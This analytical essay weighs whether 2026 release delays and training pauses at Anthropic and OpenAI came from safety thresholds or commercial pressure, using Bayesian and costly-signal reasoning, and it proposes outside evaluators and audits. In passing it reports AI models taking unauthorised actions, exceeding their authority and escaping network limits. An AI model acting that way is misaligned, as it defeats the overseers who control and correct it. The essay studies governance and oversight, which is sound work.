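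The last condition, that OpenAI's safeguards remain stronger than the rival's, is weak on its own. If OpenAI's filters stop 99% of dangerous requests and a rival's stop 60%, OpenAI could drop to 65% and still meet it. The main constraint is therefore the condition on overall risk, and OpenAI decides whether it has met that one. Companies in a race to the top can copy exceptions as easily as safeguards, and Anthropic had put a similar clause in its policy in October 2024.

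Anthropic went further in February 2026, when version 3.0 of its policy removed its 2023 promise to pause training more powerful models if it could not keep its safeguards adequate. Its commitment to delay now applies only when it believes that it has a significant lead over competitors and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

Anthropic argued that if a careful company paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do useful safety research. It also said that it was hard to prove whether a model had crossed a threshold, that the political climate was hostile to regulation, and that a company could hardly meet high-level security requirements alone. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told *Time* that it made little sense for the company to bind itself while competitors were racing ahead.

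This is the clearest case of commercial pressure on a developer's rules, because Anthropic gave its rivals' behaviour as a reason for the change. Its argument is serious if nobody would follow its example and its research needs frontier models. But the new rule resembles the leader's behaviour in the race model, where the leader takes fewer precautions as its lead shrinks. The old promise would have applied in a close race, which is when the model predicts the greatest danger.

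### Business reasons to hold a model back

A developer may also restrict or delay a release for commercial reasons, such as a shortage of chips. When OpenAI launched GPT-4.5 in February 2025, only subscribers to its most expensive plan got it at first. Sam Altman said the company had run out of GPUs, the processors that run its models, and would extend access once it had more.

Scarce capacity also makes it profitable to choose customers by price. Suppose a company can run only 100,000 tasks a day on a new model, and selected customers will pay $20 for each of those tasks while the general public will pay $2. Opening the model to everyone would bring in no more money, so the company could limit access to the selected customers and describe this as a safety measure without giving up any sales.

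Fear of copying is another reason, since competitors can train their own models on the outputs of a better one. OpenAI hid the raw reasoning of its o1 model from users in 2024, citing competitive advantage, user experience and the option of monitoring that reasoning. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* cites an estimate by Epoch AI that freely downloadable models trail the best closed ones by about four months. If rivals catch up mainly through their own research, a two-month delay could halve a developer's lead. If they need to copy the released model, the four months start only at release, so a delay shortens the lead much less.

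A company may also gain publicity from a model that it says is too dangerous to release, because customers and investors can take the warning as a sign that the model is powerful. When Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Fortune's *What Anthropic’s too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO* (2026) connected the decision with the company's planned sale of shares. According to Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller*, the computer scientist Wendy Hall was shocked by Anthropic researchers' public statements about extinction but thought that some of this could be "PR and marketing" as companies approached the stock market. A company can benefit from such publicity even if the danger is real.

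### What a share listing adds

Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026. A company that does this has to publish a prospectus, and investors can sue if it contains material errors. This makes a prospectus useful evidence about commercial incentives, though lawyers also fill it with warnings to protect the company.

Wang and Soni, who saw a draft in September, reported that Anthropic tied customers' use, and therefore its revenue, to new models. Anthropic described a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases as inherent to staying at the frontier. Yeni Şafak reported that models less than six months old had brought in more than 80% of the previous quarter's revenue, and that Anthropic warned its safety measures could slow its progress relative to less constrained competitors. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, Anthropic also acknowledged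 that deciding whether a model is safe enough to release involves judgement. Commercial pressure can influence that judgement without anyone breaking a rule.

Amodei's essay of 12 September called on the industry to slow down, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days later. thezvi quotes Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, as saying that the call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines". Investors therefore could not treat the essay as a forecast that Anthropic would release fewer models.

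The filing means that the essay alone gives no reason to expect a delay to any particular Claude model. It does not prove that the essay was insincere, because Amodei had asked for a coordinated slowdown, and a company can want a rule for everyone without following it alone. Dagens PS reported that Anthropic, in an explanation published with Opus 5.5, said its call was largely about models able to automate AI research completely, which it expected developers to be able to train soon.

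On 19 November, the day trading began, Amodei made a stronger promise. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* quoted him as saying that Anthropic would pace both training and deployment, take as long as it needed to be confident its systems were safe, and "not bend to either business or political pressure". The promise covers the company's own releases, which the filing had excluded from the earlier call. He set no minimum testing period and no standard for how confident the company must be, so an outsider would find it hard to show that Anthropic had broken it.

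Anthropic's public shareholders can't vote to force a release. The Tech Portal reported that the company's founders hold 50.1% of the votes through a single special share, and that a separate trust elects four of the seven directors. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' interests with its stated mission. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might value the shares less for this reason.

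Investors can still sell their shares, and a falling share price would reduce the wealth of employees who own shares and make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money, which it may need to do again. The company has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, mostly for computing. It owes $69.8 billion of this within a year, slightly more than its annual revenue at the third-quarter rate. It will still owe this money if sales slow, and a new model is its main way to increase sales.

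For now, the listing may have reduced the pressure. Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and expected about $79 billion from the sale. Together, these are about three times the commitments due within a year. Amodei argued that the money made it easier to do the right thing. That is reasonable for the next few launches, but meeting the long-term commitments depends on rapid growth.

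A listing can also discourage a company from publishing safety information. thezvi thinks Anthropic may be unable to release its perplexity scores before a quiet period ends on 14 December, because investors could ask why the prospectus left them out. OpenAI, which has published its own scores, is still private. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) reported that Altman had signalled that OpenAI would not list amid growing safety risks. According to Yeni Şafak, OpenAI planned to wait until 2027 to see how the market received its rival.

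## Telling a threshold decision from a commercial one

A developer can have both safety and commercial reasons for the same decision, so most facts about a release fit either explanation. A threshold determined the decision if the same company, in the same market, would have decided differently had it found something different about the model. Nobody can rerun a release with a different finding, so outsiders have to infer whether the threshold mattered from what the company did, when it did it and what it let other people see.

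### The likelihood test

An observation counts as evidence for one explanation only if it is more likely under that explanation than under the other. Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect:

new odds = old odds × (likelihood under a threshold decision / likelihood under a commercial decision)

In an example with invented numbers, an outsider starts out thinking that a company's decision is equally likely to be a threshold decision or a commercial one. She then learns that the company published, before testing, the score that would count as crossing its threshold. If companies do this in 60% of threshold decisions and 20% of commercial ones, the odds that this was a threshold decision rise to 3 to 1, or a probability of 75%. Next she reads a press release that calls the decision responsible. Companies might issue one in 90% of threshold decisions and 80% of commercial ones, so the probability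 rises only to 77%.

Ten independent facts, each as weak as the press release, would together more than triple the odds. Interviews in which executives repeat the same message are not independent, so nine more would add little to the first. Two people can also weigh the evidence identically and still disagree about the company because they started with different estimates. Someone who initially believed that thresholds determine one decision in ten would reach only 25% after learning about the published score.

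The test also needs a third explanation, which is that a company's leaders may hold a model back because they think it is dangerous, although no written rule requires it. Suppose the three explanations start out equally likely and the company then accepts an expensive delay. If the chance of such a delay is 60% under a rule, 60% under the leaders' own judgement and 20% under commercial motives, the probability of the commercial explanation falls from 33% to 14%. The other two rise to 43% each, so the outsider still can't tell them apart. The difference matters for the next release because leaders who relied on their own judgement can change their minds without breaking any rule.

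### Observations that discriminate

Six observations separate the explanations better than a company's own description of its motives:

- The developer wrote the rule before it had the results. A company that writes or rewords a rule afterwards can fit it to the decision it already prefers.
- Testing ended before the company fixed the release date. If the date came first, a worrying late result has to compete with a launch that staff have already planned and customers may already expect.
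- The safeguard fits the threatened harm. Keeping exploit-writing from unvetted users fits a fear of cyberattacks. Keeping the whole model for the most expensive subscription doesn't, because criminals can subscribe too.
- The company applied the same rule when it hurt. A company that follows its rules only when they cost nothing would have behaved the same way without them.
- Outsiders saw the evidence. A company whose results don't support its decision has a reason to keep them private.
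- The developer bore a cost that commercial motives alone would not have led it to accept.

None of these is conclusive. A company may keep test results private because they would help attackers, and it may set a launch date early but be prepared to move it. An admission that seems to hurt the company may also help it. In November, nine days before its shares began trading, Anthropic told investors that it had reached its threshold for AI research. It thereby took on a duty to justify its safeguards, but it also told prospective shareholders that its research was speeding up dramatically.

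### Costly signals

A costly signal is an action that is credible because its burden would deter an insincere actor. The economist Michael Spence developed the idea in 1973 to explain why employers value degrees. An employer can infer something about a worker's ability from a degree, even if the course taught nothing useful, as long as less able workers would find the degree too hard to earn.

Delaying a release is evidence that a developer is sincere about reducing risk only if the delay costs more than the company gains in publicity. Suppose a reputation for caution is worth $300 million to any developer, and a sincere developer also values the reduction in risk at $500 million. If a delay costs $600 million, only the sincere developer will accept it. If it costs $100 million, sincere and insincere developers will both accept it, so outsiders can't tell from the delay which kind of developer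 it is.

The signal therefore depends on how much the company loses overall, which companies have reason to overstate. They can do this by counting the work that stopped and leaving out the work that replaced it. After OpenAI restricted work on Astra in August, about 59 of every 100 chips that had been running Astra-class models stopped doing so, but other work soon took up the equivalent of about 50 chips, so the net reduction was about nine.

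A sacrifice is also weak evidence of a company's sincerity when the company didn't know how much it was giving up. Amodei told an audience at the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic had delayed its first version of Claude by about six months because it was unsure of the model's safety. The delay let OpenAI's ChatGPT reach the public first, which turned out to be an enormous advantage that nobody had foreseen.

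Moving staff is harder to fake than announcing a delay, because the staff know whether they were moved. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that Anthropic had moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams while product teams stopped developing new features. Each reassigned team had to meet certain security criteria before returning. Anthropic still recovered some of what it gave up, because customers also pay for reliability and privacy.

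### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, mainly so that they could find and repair flaws in important software. The system card says that the Responsible Scaling Policy did not require this restriction. The policy has thresholds for biological and chemical weapons and for AI research, but none for cyberattacks. So by the company's own account, a threshold did not determine this decision, but it is unclear whether its leaders acted out of caution or for commercial gain.

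The best outside evidence came from the UK AI Security Institute, which tested Mythos Preview on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. The model completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts, which no model the institute had tested before had done. With so few attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The simulated network had no defenders, so the result does not show that the model could break into a well-protected company.

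The model's three complete attacks are evidence against the charge that Anthropic invented the danger to attract attention. They are less useful against the charge that Anthropic used a real danger as publicity before selling shares, because the model would have passed the test in that case too. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post by a software developer, finds that each of the company's warnings in 2026 came close to a product launch or a financing event. The author admits he cannot prove anyone planned this. Anthropic launches products and raises money so often that a warning on almost any date would be near one or the other.

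The timing of the wider release could also reflect either commercial motives or caution. According to The Next Web, Anthropic filed confidentially for its share listing on 1 June and released Claude Fable 5, the filtered version of Mythos, on 9 June. A company preparing a listing would want a leading product on sale by then. But a cautious company would also release the model once its filters worked, and might have finished them in June regardless of the listing.

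Caution is the more likely explanation for the restriction, although Anthropic also gained publicity from it. Anthropic chose organisations that maintain widely used software and offered them up to $100 million of free use, whereas a company short of chips would have sold access to whoever paid most. The safeguard was far from perfect, since Tech Trenches reports that an unauthorised group gained access to the model on the day Anthropic announced it. The blog post also quotes Amodei's claim that holding the model back from February to June probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". If that is right, Anthropic gave up a large advantage and could foresee this, because it already knew how strong the model was.

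### GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High for cyberattacks in February 2026 because it could no longer rule that level out. The rule requiring this was almost ten months old by then. Because of the rating, OpenAI delayed API access, routed some suspicious requests to a weaker model and set up a trusted-access programme for security professionals. These restrictions fit the risk of cyberattacks, and there is little reason to think OpenAI would have added them all on launch day without the High rating.

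The complaint concerned a different safeguard. Within days, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken California's SB 53 by releasing the model without the protections that its framework requires against a misaligned model. The framework requires these protections before large-scale internal use, so the allegation concerned the company's own use of the model as well as the public's.

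OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It said the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the extra protections were meant to apply only when a model combines High cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to pursue a goal over a long period without help. Its tests suggested that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy, and it said internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, agreed. The Midas Project answered that OpenAI could not be sure of that, because an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had already ranked first on a prominent measure of the length of tasks models can complete alone.

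OpenAI may have intended this interpretation when it wrote the framework. The condition makes sense because a model that loses track of its goal after an hour is less likely to carry out a long attack on its own. But OpenAI set out this interpretation in the system card on the day it released the model. It could have published the clarification weeks earlier if it had always understood the rule this way, but not if it found the missing safeguard just before launch. The late date is therefore more likely under commercial pressure, though a team that hadn't noticed the ambiguity would have been just as late.

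OpenAI also launched the model on the same day Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. The timing suggests that competition influenced the date, but it reveals almost nothing about the safeguards, which OpenAI would have had to decide on beforehand. The restrictions on users look like the result of a threshold, but the decision to launch without the misalignment safeguards does not, because the rule could be read more strictly and OpenAI chose the reading that allowed the launch. A dated internal document recording OpenAI's reading before it had the test results would largely answer the complaint.

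### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October 2026 but shelved it. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, which lists the year's incidents, dates the decision to 28 September and attributes it to safety concerns that OpenAI's researchers had raised. The company said it had to weigh the model's capability against its unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI launched GPT-6.1 Sol, another model in the same family.

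OpenAI's framework could have led to this. It requires a model above a threshold to have adequate protection against its own misaligned actions. A model exceeding its authority is evidence that the protection is inadequate, in which case the framework would forbid the release.

However, OpenAI has not published such a finding. When it rated GPT-6.1 Terra Critical for cyberattacks in late October, Terra was only the second model with that rating, after the original GPT-6 Astra, so GPT-6.1 Astra had apparently not received one publicly. OpenAI released both models rated Critical, so the rating alone can't explain why it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. The explanation has to lie in the model's behaviour or in the safeguards around it.

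The launch of Sol supports two readings. If safety researchers could stop one model while a related one went ahead, the company was probably judging each model separately, as a good review does. But Sol also reduced the commercial cost of stopping the other model. Customers still got something new, and the original Astra had been on sale for less than a month, so OpenAI gave up the improvement from one version to the next rather than its whole flagship business.

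Safety and commercial motives are also hard to separate because a model that ignores its instructions is both dangerous and a bad product. A business that asks an agent to tidy a database doesn't want it to log into another company's system, and OpenAI could have shelved the model purely to keep such customers. Concern about the model's behaviour explains the decision much better than a shortage of chips or a marketing plan, but the public evidence can't show whether the deciding factor was a threshold, the researchers' objections or the fear of angry customers. A published Safeguards Report that found the protections inadequate would settle most of this.

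### OpenAI's training pauses

OpenAI paused some of its training in August and again in September, partly because of a security incident at Hugging Face in July. The evidence about the two pauses differs.

OpenAI wrote its rule to halt development at the Critical level almost 16 months before the August pause. The controls it placed on work on Astra were consistent with a fear that a model would break out. OpenAI also acted before it had proof, though it could have waited. These facts are all more likely if the threshold influenced the decision.

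The two-week halt to reinforcement learning is harder to classify, because OpenAI gave both the July incident and the early evidence about Astra as reasons, and either might have been enough. Moving chips to other work kept the cost of the halt down, and OpenAI still began releasing Astra on 3 September, within a month of the first warning.

OpenAI's September pause in training and evaluation followed an agent's escape from its network limits. Neither the High nor the Critical level describes an event like this, and OpenAI did not announce that a model had crossed a threshold. The company was responding to something that had already gone wrong, and it could decide how long the pause should last.

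OpenAI wrote two months later that this pause came at a "real competitive cost", without giving a figure. That is plausible, because idle research teams and unused chips are expensive. But OpenAI was also complaining that it has to make such decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards, and its argument for shared standards is stronger if acting alone looks expensive. The competitive cost also depends on what rivals were doing. Axios reported at the start of September that both OpenAI and Anthropic were slowing some releases and pausing some training, though neither was stopping.

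Commercial motives could also explain the September pause. Another escape could have led to lawsuits, new rules or the loss of large customers, so a company that cared only about money might have paused for a few days. It would have had less reason to pause evaluation too, since evaluation shows whether its next product works. OpenAI's threshold rules probably account for much of the August pause. The September pause was an emergency measure, and it is weak evidence of whether the company would stop because of a test result alone.

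### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Amodei proposed principles for a law on frontier AI and described steps Anthropic was taking voluntarily (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage saying that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic wanted better security for its weights and better alignment first. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (UNN, 2026) adds that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January, and that it has fixed more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems.

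Anthropic's prospectus, filed on 26 October, had disclosed what was apparently the same delay before the essay did. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) reported at the time that the prospectus disclosed a delay of more than a month to the pretraining of a new frontier model. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic presented the delay to investors as a risk and, once the shares were trading, to everyone else as leadership on safety.

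The earlier disclosure still makes the delay more believable, because a company that invented a delay in a prospectus would take a legal risk for little benefit. For this reason, Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic did move something.

The dates also show that the company's threshold for AI research probably didn't trigger the delay. Anthropic told investors it had reached that threshold on 10 November, at least 15 days after it had decided to wait. It could have waited because it expected to reach the threshold, but Amodei says it waited because it now wanted a higher standard than the one it had met so far. He doesn't specify the standard, so nobody outside the company can tell in January whether Anthropic has reached it.

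The safeguard makes sense as a response to the danger of theft, but commercial motives would also explain it. According to Hindustan Times's account of the filing, Anthropic wanted to protect its intellectual property as well as its weights. A rival that stole the weights would get a model that cost a great deal to train. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) likewise mentions only theft as the reason for the delay. The essay, written for a wider public, also gives alignment as a reason. Improving alignment before training is harder to explain as a way to protect property.

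A reader called Archimedes, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, asked whether outsiders could tell this pause from "safety-washing". Perhaps Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the following weeks on post-training anyway. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives this suspicion some support. It reports that METR found three recent unreleased models at the company, with training runs that ended in July, August to September, and September to October. A gap in November would then be unremarkable. But the report leaves unclear whether those runs were pretraining, and a company that runs them this close together may equally have planned to start another at once. Another reader replied that employees would probably expose a fake pause, which is reasonable because many of them would have to know about it.

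Amodei calls a six-week delay very substantial in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead and lost all six weeks, it would give up nearly half of it. But only the start of pretraining is delayed, and other research towards a more capable model continues in the meantime. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) used a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to estimate that the delay would push back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. He thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Even if the true figure were a week, the safety benefit would be much smaller than a six-week delay suggests.

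A launch might be delayed by more than the underlying research, so the commercial cost could differ from the safety benefit. If the next model would raise Anthropic's sales by 10%, delaying its launch by the full six weeks would cost about $770 million in revenue at the third-quarter rate, while a three-day delay would cost about $55 million. Only the larger loss comes close to one that an insincere company would refuse to accept before a share sale that raised $81 billion.

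The share price gives no reliable estimate of the cost either. Tech Trenches reports that the shares rose about 7% on the morning the delay made headlines, but index funds had to buy the stock that day for unrelated reasons. Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, three weeks before the essay. Anthropic in effect told its customers that it would keep releasing products from the current generation while delaying the next, though UNN reports that it has also suspended the general release of new frontier models.

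Anthropic adopted a less noticed rule at the same time. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model to make future models more capable. Amodei recommends a much longer period, 60 to 90 days, for a law. Yet Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept the rule while AI was taking over AI research, it would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. By that estimate, the rule would have a larger effect than the pretraining delay. Anthropic also set the rule before seeing the results it will apply to, and following it will set the company back most when a new model is most useful. Keeping the rule would therefore be better evidence than a single pause whose date the company chose.

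On balance, the pretraining delay was probably real, and a wish for stronger security explains it better than a wish for publicity. The company wanted that security partly for its own benefit. No published threshold required the delay, and the company may have given up little by delaying.

### What outside checks could add

In all five cases, the missing evidence is mostly dates and documents that the developer already has. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a non-profit working on AI standards, made a similar point about the summer's pauses. He told Fortune (2026) that the public needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" and that companies were still making ad hoc decisions to slow down.

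Embedded evaluators could supply some of this evidence. They are outside experts who work inside a developer, with roughly an employee's access, to judge whether its safety practices are adequate and whether staff follow them. An evaluator who had been at Anthropic in October could say whether the company had planned to start pretraining in November, and one at OpenAI in February could say when it first interpreted its rule on misalignment safeguards. Evaluators could also check compliance with the 14-day rule, which exempts safety work and so depends on Anthropic classifying each project honestly.

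In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to working with such evaluators in September, and OpenAI made the same commitment. Anthropic had begun working with them by 30 November, according to Amodei, and UNN reports that METR agreed in October to evaluate Anthropic's models and safety practices. OpenAI has since given METR and three other organisations access to its internal models and systems. thezvi argues that neither company has delivered the full employee-like access it promised, because both have intellectual property to hide and find real openness expensive and annoying.

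METR's study of how fast Anthropic is progressing shows how close access can change an estimate. The study began before the commitment and is separate from it, as Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* explains, but METR had similar access. From 12 August to 29 October, it could see results for unreleased models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that a system card had put the speed-up at 1.7 times, while METR estimated 1.9 because it could include unreleased models. The 95% interval was 1.5 to 2.8.

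METR also weighed the company's evidence. Anthropic employees estimated in informal polls that the newest internal model made them around 12 times as productive. METR considered these polls very weak evidence, because employees had put little effort into their answers and one person's faster work doesn't speed up the whole company equally. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but was not confident in that conclusion.

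In this study, according to Infobae, Anthropic's redactions removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful, so readers have to trust METR's judgement more than they should need to. METR takes no payment for such work, though Scripps News reports that developers give it access to their models and free tokens to run them, which it also uses for research. An evaluator that needs a company's permission to continue its work has some reason to avoid offending that company, even if it isn't paid.

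The study was about the pace of research, not whether a particular model should have gone on sale. Outsiders could learn that only if evaluators had the right to publish a short judgement on each important decision, even if the company redacted the evidence behind it. A sentence such as "the safeguards met the standard the company had written before testing" would reveal no trade secrets.

Auditors would have the narrower job of comparing what a company did with what it promised. Illinois will require audits from 2028, and the signatories of the White House Accord have voluntarily promised external checks. Amodei wants mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations they license, and wants the government to be able to block dangerous releases. Lifland supports both, though he thinks disputes over what counts as too dangerous are unavoidable. thezvi doubts that such audits will have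 any power to constrain companies. He points out that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with Californian law and keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy alongside it. An auditor who checked only the compliance framework could approve a company that had broken its stricter promises.

The easiest improvement would be for developers to publish evaluation dates. They already disclose some, as OpenAI did for its preliminary and firm findings on Astra. A system card could also state when the company set the launch date, when the last dangerous-capability test ended, when the decision-makers received the results and when they approved the safeguards. If the company set the launch date first and never moved it, readers would know to examine the late results closely.

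A company can keep its launch plans from rivals and still prove later what they were. It could write down its schedule and the rule it intends to apply, then publish only a cryptographic hash of the document, a short code computed from the text that doesn't reveal the text itself. After the release, the company would publish the document, and anyone could recompute the hash to confirm that the text hadn't changed. If Anthropic had done this with its training schedule in the summer, outsiders could now check whether it had planned a November start.
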